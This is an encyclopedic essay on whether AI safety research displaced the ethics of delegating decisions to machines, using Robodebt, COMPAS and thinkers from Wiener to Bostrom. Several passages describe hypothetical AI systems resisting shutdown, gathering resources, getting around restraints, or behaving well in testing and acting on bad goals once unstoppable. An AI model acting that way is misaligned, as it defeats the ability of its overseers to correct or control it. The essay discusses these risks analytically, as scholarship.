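# Has AI safety research displaced the ethics of delegating decisions to machines?

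## Delegated decisions and the distraction argument

AI ethics and AI safety are both fields of research on harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics study harm to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent harm from AI, and many of them concentrate on highly capable systems, including ones that nobody has built yet. Since about 2016, critics have made the distraction argument, which is that this concern with future AI takes attention, money and talent away from harm that software already does. Defenders of AI safety reply that the two fields study overlapping problems, and that people who worry about one set of harms do not worry less about the other.

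Much of the present harm comes from automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or bail. These systems need not contain AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* traces the practice back to before AI and includes simple rule-based programs, such as one that uses a formula to calculate a payment rate. Delegation means handing a decision about a person to a machine when a person or institution would otherwise make it.

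Delegating a decision to a machine raises four questions: whether a machine should make the decision at all, who answers for it, whether the people affected can contest it, and whether the system decides as intended. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good case for distinguishing these questions because its software was so simple. The lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it "was not technically an AI system".

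### What Robodebt automated

Australian law sets income support by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Staff then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for details. The department raised a debt only after these steps. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the Robodebt scheme, describes this process in her overview, which Tasmanian Times reprints in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

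In 2015 the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. In place of 20,000 files a year, the department now proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, with as little human involvement as it could manage. The process ran like this:

1. Software compared the employer's figure for the year with what the recipient had declared.
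2. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole financial year.
4. Wherever the averaged amount was more than she could earn before her benefit shrank, the department assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, with a penalty of 10 per cent on top.
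5. The department then recovered the money from her current benefit, from her tax refund or through debt collectors.

### The averaging error

In a hypothetical case, Dana earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, with no other income. She correctly reports zero earnings each fortnight she is on benefit, and she owes the government nothing. Her employer reports the annual total to the tax office and lists the full financial year as the period it covers.

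Some years later, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Because Dana reported zero income for 13 fortnights, she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Her false debt is smaller than A$13,000, because a benefit normally falls by only part of what a person earns. Write *b*(*y*) for the benefit due in a fortnight with income *y*. The law entitled Dana to 13 × *b*(0). Averaging allows her only 13 × *b*(1,000). The false debt is therefore

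*D* = 13 × [*b*(0) − *b*(1,000)],

which is above zero whenever A$1,000 is more than she may earn before her benefit shrinks. With the penalty she faces a demand for 1.1 × *D*.

Averaging understates Dana's earnings in the working half of the year by the same A$13,000 by which it overstates them in the other half, but she drew no benefit while she worked, so she gets no credit for the understatement. Averaging would not have harmed someone paid the same annual amount in 26 equal instalments. The method goes wrong for people with intermittent earnings, the people income support exists for. An expert who reported to the royal commission made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

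### How many people it reached, and how it ended

Averaging was supposed to be the fallback for people who gave no better information. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would use averaging in most cases. The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

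Newspapers reported many wrong debts that summer, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. In November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court made a declaration consistent with the Solicitor-General's advice. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

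Counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things. The 866,857 figure is for cases. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimated that the department had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The safest minimum is the 381,000 people who got money back.

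Compensation took longer than refunds. A first class action brought group members about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share that money, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

### Which of the four questions the scheme failed

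Whether Robodebt worked as intended depends on whose intention counts. The software had ordinary faults: it sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. But the averaging was deliberate. Officials had chosen to replace actual fortnightly income with a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters), and the program computed it. The averaging would have passed an engineer's test against the department's specification but failed a lawyer's test against the Social Security Act, and departmental lawyers had raised the problem in 2014.

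The scheme failed more plainly in how it let people contest decisions. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online. They expected recipients to document earnings from up to five years before, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. According to a whistleblower whose claims appear in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department also forbade staff to check results against evidence that people had already supplied. Some recipients won at a tribunal on the ground that averaging alone proves nothing. The department corrected their debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. Holmes's recommendations, listed in full in Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), include a clear path to review for anyone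 subject to an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and a body with power to audit such systems.

Very few people were held to account for the scheme, and only years later. Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials who were preparing the submission to Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not admit key statements from its investigation. The Commonwealth agreed to the second settlement without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed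 Settlement* (2025).

Hardly anyone in charge seems to have asked whether to delegate at all. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Holmes found no "critical analysis or reflection on whether it should, or even could, be done" among the officials who made the decisions. Those officials counted how many reviews were completed and how much money was saved.

If the department had got the arithmetic right, Dana would have had no false debt, which matters a great deal. But the department would still have been demanding old payslips from hundreds of thousands of people, with nobody to answer the phone, on a scale that no one had justified. Research that makes a system do what its owner intends can leave the other three questions unanswered. This is the worry behind the most interesting form of the distraction argument.

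However, Robodebt is not evidence for the distraction argument. Holmes traced the scheme to a drive for savings, hostility to welfare recipients and dishonest officials, and she did not include worry about future AI among the causes. Institutions can neglect the ethics of delegation for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### AI safety, alignment and existential risk

The term "AI safety" has a broad and a narrow use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad one, in which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased lending software then counts, and AI ethics falls largely inside AI safety. The narrow use, which is the one critics target, covers research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini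 argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, yet treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal in practice. They think the boundary matters because it affects who works with whom and which experts politicians hear. The distraction argument has to be about the narrow use, because a field cannot very well displace a part of itself.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. The usual illustration of failure is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

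The argument connecting the three is roughly as follows. People find it hard to state exactly what they want from a machine. A capable system with a badly stated goal would have reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. If it were also much more intelligent than its operators, they might be unable to correct it. Separately, people could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons.

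Alignment is closely related to the question of whether a system decides as intended. But a system can follow its designers' aims even when those aims are the problem, as Robodebt showed.

### The distraction argument in five forms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They object to multiplying even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any present injustice, but they do not dismiss long-term risk. They also think the debate shifts from which AI systems people want to how to align a superintelligence whose arrival everyone takes for granted.

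The distraction argument takes at least five forms, each with its own test, and one can be true when another is false. For example, a donor can move a grant without making any newspaper reader less worried about privacy.

| Form | What critics expect to shrink | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Work on whether to delegate, who answers and how people contest decisions | Agendas of research groups that took up AI safety, against similar groups that did not |
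| Public attention | Concern about bias, privacy and wrongful decisions | Readers of extinction warnings, against randomly chosen readers of something else |
| Money and careers | Grants and jobs for work on present harms | What the same donors and graduates would have chosen otherwise |
| Published research | Papers on present harms | The output of AI ethics, against a credible estimate of its output without the growth of AI safety |
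| Law and policy | Rules for systems already in use, and staff to enforce them | Places where extinction risk entered the debate, against similar places where it did not |

Displacement is a loss caused by the growth of something else. A field can lose in the number of its papers, in their share of the total, or in the questions they address. Suppose one year has 100 papers on AI ethics and 100 on AI safety, and a later year has 150 and 450. The number of ethics papers has risen by half, but their share has fallen from a half to a quarter. A falling share does real damage where the total is fixed, as with a legislature's time or a newspaper's front page, and much less where the total can grow. Now suppose that all 150 later ethics papers measure error rates and none addresses whether an agency should automate the decision. The field has then lost that question, and only someone who reads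 the papers will notice.

A rise from 100 to 150 ethics papers also does not show that nothing was lost. The loss is the number of ethics papers there would have been without the growth of AI safety, minus the number there actually were. The same rise could therefore reflect a loss of 50 papers, if researchers would otherwise have written 200, or a gain of 30, if they would have written 120.

Critics have mostly not supplied that comparison. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from versions in the press, where Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell are among its better-known advocates. In their reconstruction, the argument first claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies frame those discussions around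 the future, and turns legislators' attention to AI that does not exist yet. It then claims that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone. The argument is weak on causation because, although investment in generative AI did soar in 2023, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that and the rise in worry about extinction.

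They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs are likely. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Part of their case is that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady. This is evidence against an absolute decline, but it doesn't show whether AI ethics' share of attention fell or whether work on delegated decisions declined. It also has the same weakness as the critics' case, because ChatGPT may have raised interest in AI ethics too, and nobody knows how far that interest would have risen on its own.

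## From the ethics of delegation to AI safety, 1960 to 2015

Several people were asking whether a machine should make a decision at all before AI safety could have displaced the question. A mathematician raised part of it in 1960, and a computer scientist and a philosopher disagreed about it in the 1970s. From the 1990s, ethicists and lawyers worked on blame and appeals. Some of their successors had already stopped asking the question while AI safety was still a tiny field.

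### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned by reviewing earlier games and changing how they weighted the pieces and positions. After 10 to 20 hours, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

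Wiener thought a machine can escape its users' control simply by being faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. They may be able to understand everything it does, but too late to stop it. They need both a way to stop the machine and timely information that it needs stopping, and its speed deprives them of that information. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he can't tell where his limbs are.

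The delay does the most damage when the machine has the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running on a program that maximises output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and then wins a real war on points while destroying the country it fights for. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine once it is running, they should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

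Wiener is mostly concerned here with whether a system decides as intended, though he also argues that people should not delegate to a machine they can't interrupt unless they are sure of the purpose they have given it. He says little about accountability or appeals, perhaps because in most of his examples the harm falls on whoever gave the order. The factory owner bankrupted by his own program has a strong reason to fix it. The department that ran Robodebt had much less reason to look for the mistake, because the scheme took money from other people.

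Researchers in both later fields claim Wiener as a forerunner. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, credits him with foreseeing the ethical consequences of computing around the end of the Second World War. On LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk long before the topic was popular, a post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* noted a "strong overlap" with the forum's own themes. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the existential-risk side of AI safety to the same paper and reads Wiener as warning that capable machines may question human control and then dominate people. That reading relies on one short passage, in which Wiener says that a slave-owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient but can't have both completely. Most of the paper is about machines that obey too literally. Still, researchers in both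 fields could draw on him without much distortion, because a benefits program and a future general AI could both pursue the wrong purpose faster than anyone corrects them.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's reply

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them.

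Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might make judicial or psychiatric decisions, and might even get some of them right, but he objected that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, which people can program. Choosing, which Weizenbaum thought judges do, takes judgment, which draws on emotion and other things that nobody can put into numbers.

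He later gave computer scientists a more modest rule, "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do", as recorded by Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), who ran the working group where he proposed it. The rule forbids only the automation of wrongs, whereas the book forbids automating some things that are fine when a person does them. The rule would have been enough to forbid Robodebt, since a clerk who averaged incomes by hand and raised debts on the result would also have been breaking the law.

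In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) began with the objection that computers don't make decisions because people only use them to decide. He thought this confused the ability to make a decision with the power to make it. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. Moor argued that people can give a computer that power, and that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

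Moor argued that we have to test a computer to find out how well it makes decisions. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, we can judge it by its wins and losses without hearing its reasons. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, its record is less informative, so its reasons matter more. Moor's example of a computer coping with fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapy acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor pointed out that a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one. He thought a computer judge could in principle give excellent reasons too, and he saw no proof in Weizenbaum's work that people would have to reject them.

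Moor's reply to Weizenbaum addressed competence, which Weizenbaum had mostly conceded. Weizenbaum was asking who is entitled to decide, and Moor's own distinction between ability and power fits that worry well. Moor granted that there may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to make some decisions, but he did not say what they might be.

Moor then tested three rules that people might use to limit computers, and rejected each with a counterexample:

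- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, doctors' wish to diagnose would not outweigh that.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans make better. But some work is so dangerous or dull that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. But suppose computers drive cars far more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever people override them.

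He would permanently bar computers only from decisions about basic goals and values, and the priorities among them. He admitted that this excludes very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. For every other decision, he said people must keep asking how good the computer is, how that has been shown, and why using it is better in this case. He worried that economic pressure would stop them asking. His example was a company that announces that a computer has "decided" on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only listed the staff with the least seniority.

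Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody can fence values off in this way, because they are intertwined with the decisions themselves. A hypothetical bail program illustrates the difficulty. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, *H* the harm of that crime, and *L* the harm of jailing someone who would have committed none. Jailing does less expected harm than release when

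*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If the crime and the wrongful jailing are equally bad, the program should jail anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. If the crime is four times as bad, the cut-off drops to 20 per cent, and a defendant at 30 per cent who would have gone home is jailed instead. Data about defendants can't show which cut-off is right. Moor could reply that people should set the two harms, *H* and *L*, and leave only the probability *p* to the machine. That works if somebody knowingly sets them, but a programmer can also just pick a cut-off and build a value judgment into the system without meaning to.

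In 1979, Moor kept the question of whether to delegate decisions to machines, but narrowed it largely to measuring competence and consequences.

### Who answers, and who can appeal

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability and revisit them for machine learning. First, so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to blame any of them ("many hands"). Second, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs". Third, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Fourth, companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

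Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had relied on software for protection that hardware provided in earlier models. Nissenbaum's remedies included a proper standard of care for programmers and strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm whether or not anyone proves negligence. She thought people were still at fault, but the way they produced and sold software made them hard to identify.

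Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap* argues that there might be nobody to hold responsible for what some machines do. People are ordinarily held responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can predict what it will do. Blaming either of them would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Society could give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility, and Matthias considered giving them up unrealistic.

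Matthias's argument has a fairly good answer. Someone chose to put an unpredictable machine to work, and people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't foresee the outcome, as owners of dangerous animals already are. Nissenbaum's strict liability would close much of the legal gap, though it would settle who pays and not who deserves blame. Matthias's paper also shows how quickly the question of whether to delegate can be dropped. He raised it, then dismissed it because he thought people would use the machines anyway.

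In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined automated decisions by government agencies. In one of her cases, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. She argued that programmers can unintentionally change a policy when they translate it into code, without the public notice that a rule change normally requires. The system then refuses someone a benefit and can't produce the reasons, and if that person appeals, the hearing officer may trust the computer over them. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails, test their software, open it to scrutiny, and make hearing officers justify any reliance on a computer's result.

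She also argued that fixed rules suit software reasonably well, but that agencies should leave decisions that call for discretion under a looser standard to people. This answer is more usable than Weizenbaum's or Moor's because an official can apply it to a particular programme. It would not have caught everything in Robodebt, where the income test was a fixed rule and the department coded the wrong one. The audit trails and explanations she proposed might have caught that error. Fifteen years after she wrote, the royal commission recommended something similar.

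### Machine ethics asks how, not whether

Meanwhile, another group of researchers, including Moor, had begun to ask what principles a machine should follow when it makes decisions. They called their field machine ethics. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds. Some merely have ethical consequences, such as software that affects privacy. Others have safety built into their design, such as cash machines and autopilots. An "explicit ethical agent" would represent ethical principles and reason about them, and a full ethical agent would do this as an adult human does. In a 1979 paper, Moor had asked which decisions to withhold from computers. He had not taken that paper back, but his subject was now how much ethics a computer could have.

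Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built working programs to make ethical decisions. One, which they described in *Machine Ethics* (2007), dealt with cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a care worker must either accept the refusal or try again. The program scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. It derived a general rule from cases whose answers ethicists agreed on. Under this rule, the care worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or forgo a large benefit.

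The rule is sensible, and because it is explicit, a doctor could argue with it. But it doesn't address whether a hospital should want a program's advice on such a matter, or who is responsible when staff press a patient too hard.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen compared programming a machine with a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, with letting it learn morality from experience as a child does, and they favoured a mixture of the two. They devoted a chapter to whether people want computers making moral decisions, but expected engineers to build such machines regardless. Given that expectation, it is reasonable to want the machines to behave well. But even if machines are bound to make many decisions in general, that does not settle whether a particular agency should automate a particular decision.

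### Friendly AI and the decision Moor reserved

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 because he expected an AI that could improve its own design to become far more intelligent than people. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that designers should give such an AI goals that are good for people, and make it want to keep those goals as it changes itself. He argued against relying on restraints because the AI would probably find a way around them.

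This left open which goals to give the AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed. He didn't want a few programmers to impose their own morality on everyone.

But the proposal comes very close to giving a machine the one decision that Moor had reserved for people. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would only discover humanity's own goals. People disagree, however, about what they would want if they were wiser, and they would have no independent way to check the AI's answer, so the machine would in practice settle humanity's priorities. Yudkowsky was therefore still considering delegation, in the largest form anyone could attempt, and he thought that doing it properly might be the only safe course.

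### From a refused mortgage to extinction

*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), a handbook chapter for a general academic readership, covers both the ethics of delegation and AI safety. A draft was available by 2011, when Nick Bostrom was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a hypothetical bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its algorithm never sees an applicant's race. But its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible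 to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses, which act as a proxy for race.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an algorithm that takes over a social task also takes on the task's social requirements. It should be open to inspection, predictable to the people it governs and hard to manipulate, and someone should be responsible when it fails. They also note that officials may not use their right to override a machine, because an official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will be blamed personally. This point about accountability is as good as any in Nissenbaum or Citron. They don't ask whether the bank in their example should have used an algorithm at all.

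The paper next turns to general AI. The engineers of a toaster or a reactor can list what might go wrong and design against it. A general AI would act in situations that nobody had foreseen, so its designers could not list its correct actions in advance and would have to verify what it was trying to do. The chess computer Deep Blue is a limited example, because its programmers could not predict its moves but had good reason to expect that they would tend towards winning. After a long discussion of whether machines could have moral status, the paper reaches superintelligence, where the stakes are "no longer on an individual scale". Its examples of individual stakes include a mortgage "unjustly disapproved", and its example of the larger stakes is the extinction of humanity.

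The mortgage and the other near-term cases take up about two of the chapter's seventeen pages. Its conclusion is that the ethical problems of current AI are mostly ones that designers of cars and power plants already face. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's opening example, in which a system turns down loan applications for reasons that nobody can find out, a problem that cars don't pose.

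This chapter is probably the best textual evidence from the period that AI safety displaced the ethics of delegation. It describes a present harm clearly, then ranks it below a future harm because the future one would be larger. But this is weak evidence that the chapter drew attention away from the older question. It criticizes machine-learning journals for ignoring responsibility and transparency, and it brought the example of the discriminatory lender to readers who might not otherwise have seen it.

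### Safety engineering and *Superintelligence*

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the break with machine ethics explicit when he presented *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* in 2011. He argued that people don't agree on ethics, so there is no agreed standard to program, and that a machine only as ethical as people would still be dangerous, because people do terrible things. He wanted researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe, even while they improve themselves, and to confine dangerous ones. He also wanted boards to review risky AI research, as they do for experiments on human subjects.

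This puts Yampolskiy closer to Weizenbaum than the machine ethicists were. Both opposed letting machines make ethical decisions, Weizenbaum because a machine has no proper basis for them and Yampolskiy because nobody could trust the result. Yampolskiy's alternative was to require proof that a system is safe, a test that Robodebt's averaging would have passed. That test doesn't avoid ethics entirely, because someone must first write down what "safe" means and for whom, which raises the same disagreements.

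Yampolskiy has since rejected the idea that the fields compete. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call safety "in no way an either-or issue" and expect work on safe machines to help with the problems that sceptics prioritise. Such work may help with errors and hidden faults, but it is harder to see how it would help someone decide that a task should stay with a person.

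Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a much wider public. The book distinguishes limiting what an AI can do from shaping its goals, and Bostrom doubted that limits would hold for long against an AI much more intelligent than the people controlling it. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak and act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of how it would behave later, which undercuts Moor's method of judging competence mainly by a record of performance.

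In the book, Bostrom also asked how much to delegate, as Weizenbaum and Moor had, but he asked about a machine that did not exist and on behalf of humanity as a whole. He compared an "oracle", which only answers questions, a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad aims without further orders. An oracle leaves the most decisions to people, but it also gives great power to whoever controls it, who may use it badly. Bostrom did not think the choice was obvious.

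### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers with no particular interest in superintelligence. An accompanying document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark divided research priorities into short-term and long-term work.

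| Area | Short-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Effects on jobs and inequality, and policies to soften them | |
| Law and ethics | Liability for driverless cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, professional ethics | |
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proofs about the software and machines of the day | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
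| Validity: is the specification right? | Unwanted effects of systems that meet their specification | Sound reasoning and goals in very capable systems |
| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Defence against attackers | Containment of very capable systems |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Human oversight, especially of vehicles and weapons | Systems that do not resist correction or shutdown |

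Law, ethics and economics appear only on the short-term side, while the four technical areas appear on both. This gives some support to the view that the fields overlap, since a researcher could work on verification or control without choosing between present and future harm. It also means that the document has no long-term programme for appeals or accountability, as if those problems would end before very capable systems arrived.

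Russell, Dewey and Tegmark came closest to asking whether to delegate decisions when they discussed autonomous weapons. They raised the possibility of a ban, and asked how commanders could remain responsible if armies did use such weapons. None of their headings in law and ethics mentions decisions about benefits, loans, jobs or bail. The letter's statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" doesn't specify who "we" are, so the Australian department piloting Robodebt that year could easily have agreed with it.

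The institute also went beyond that list. In the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Paula Boddington, who held one of the grants that followed the letter, identifies "what happens when AI replaces or supplements human agency" as a key issue. The article's example is an algorithm, made by the company Northpointe, that American courts used to predict reoffending.

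### Who went on asking

Computer ethicists kept asking the question. In 2006 *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still listed assessing "what decisions (if any) computers should not be allowed to make" among the purposes of its subject, and asked whether letting a computer decide could be negligent. The anthology *Computer Ethics* has a part titled "What Computers Should Not Do", which reprints Moor's 1979 paper beside one by Arthur Kuflik on when handing authority to a computer is rational and when it is an abdication. In 2008 Citron asked the same question about welfare agencies.

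Most of the people who set aside the question of whether to delegate decisions to machines were not working on AI safety. Matthias thought it unrealistic to refuse learning machines, and Wallach and Allen expected engineers to build moral machines whatever anyone wanted. They wrote between 2004 and 2009, when AI safety in the narrow sense consisted of a few people at a couple of small institutes and could hardly have displaced the question. A belief that automation was coming anyway better explains their choice, and that belief has little to do with the risk of human extinction.

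The safety writers of 2011 to 2015 mostly took over a question that others had already narrowed, whether to delegate decisions to machines, and asked it about more powerful machines. Yampolskiy answered no, and Bostrom reopened the question for superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed blame and transparency for the bank's mortgage algorithm, the case closest to the decisions that agencies and lenders were automating, but didn't ask whether the bank should use it. These are prominent works, though, so we can't tell from them how many less prominent researchers would have studied cases like the bank's if nobody had been writing about superintelligence.

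## The first distraction charges and the case for overlap, 2016 to 2020

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to invent a lender whose software discriminated, but by 2016 critics could cite real cases. In May of that year the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Julia Angwin and colleagues examined COMPAS, the Northpointe program that courts used to predict reoffending. In June Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, cited their findings in the New York Times and complained that worry about superintelligence was drawing attention away from this kind of harm.

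### The dispute over COMPAS

Angwin and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had rated 47.7 per cent of white reoffenders as lower risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

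Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a high score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Of the defendants rated higher risk, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. In each group it flags 60 per cent of future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. If 500 people in group A will reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 people who won't. If only 200 people in group B will reoffend, it flags 120 of them, along with 80 who won't. The tool therefore wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people in group A who won't reoffend (200 of 500), but only 10 per cent of those in group B (80 of 800).

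In general, let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups, *f* must be higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the tool makes no false accusations. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters. Data can't determine that choice, just as it couldn't determine the cut-off in the bail program above.

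The value of *p* is itself doubtful. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that the developers of such tools use arrests as a proxy for crime because nobody observes crime directly. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, arrests will overstate how much more often Black defendants offend.

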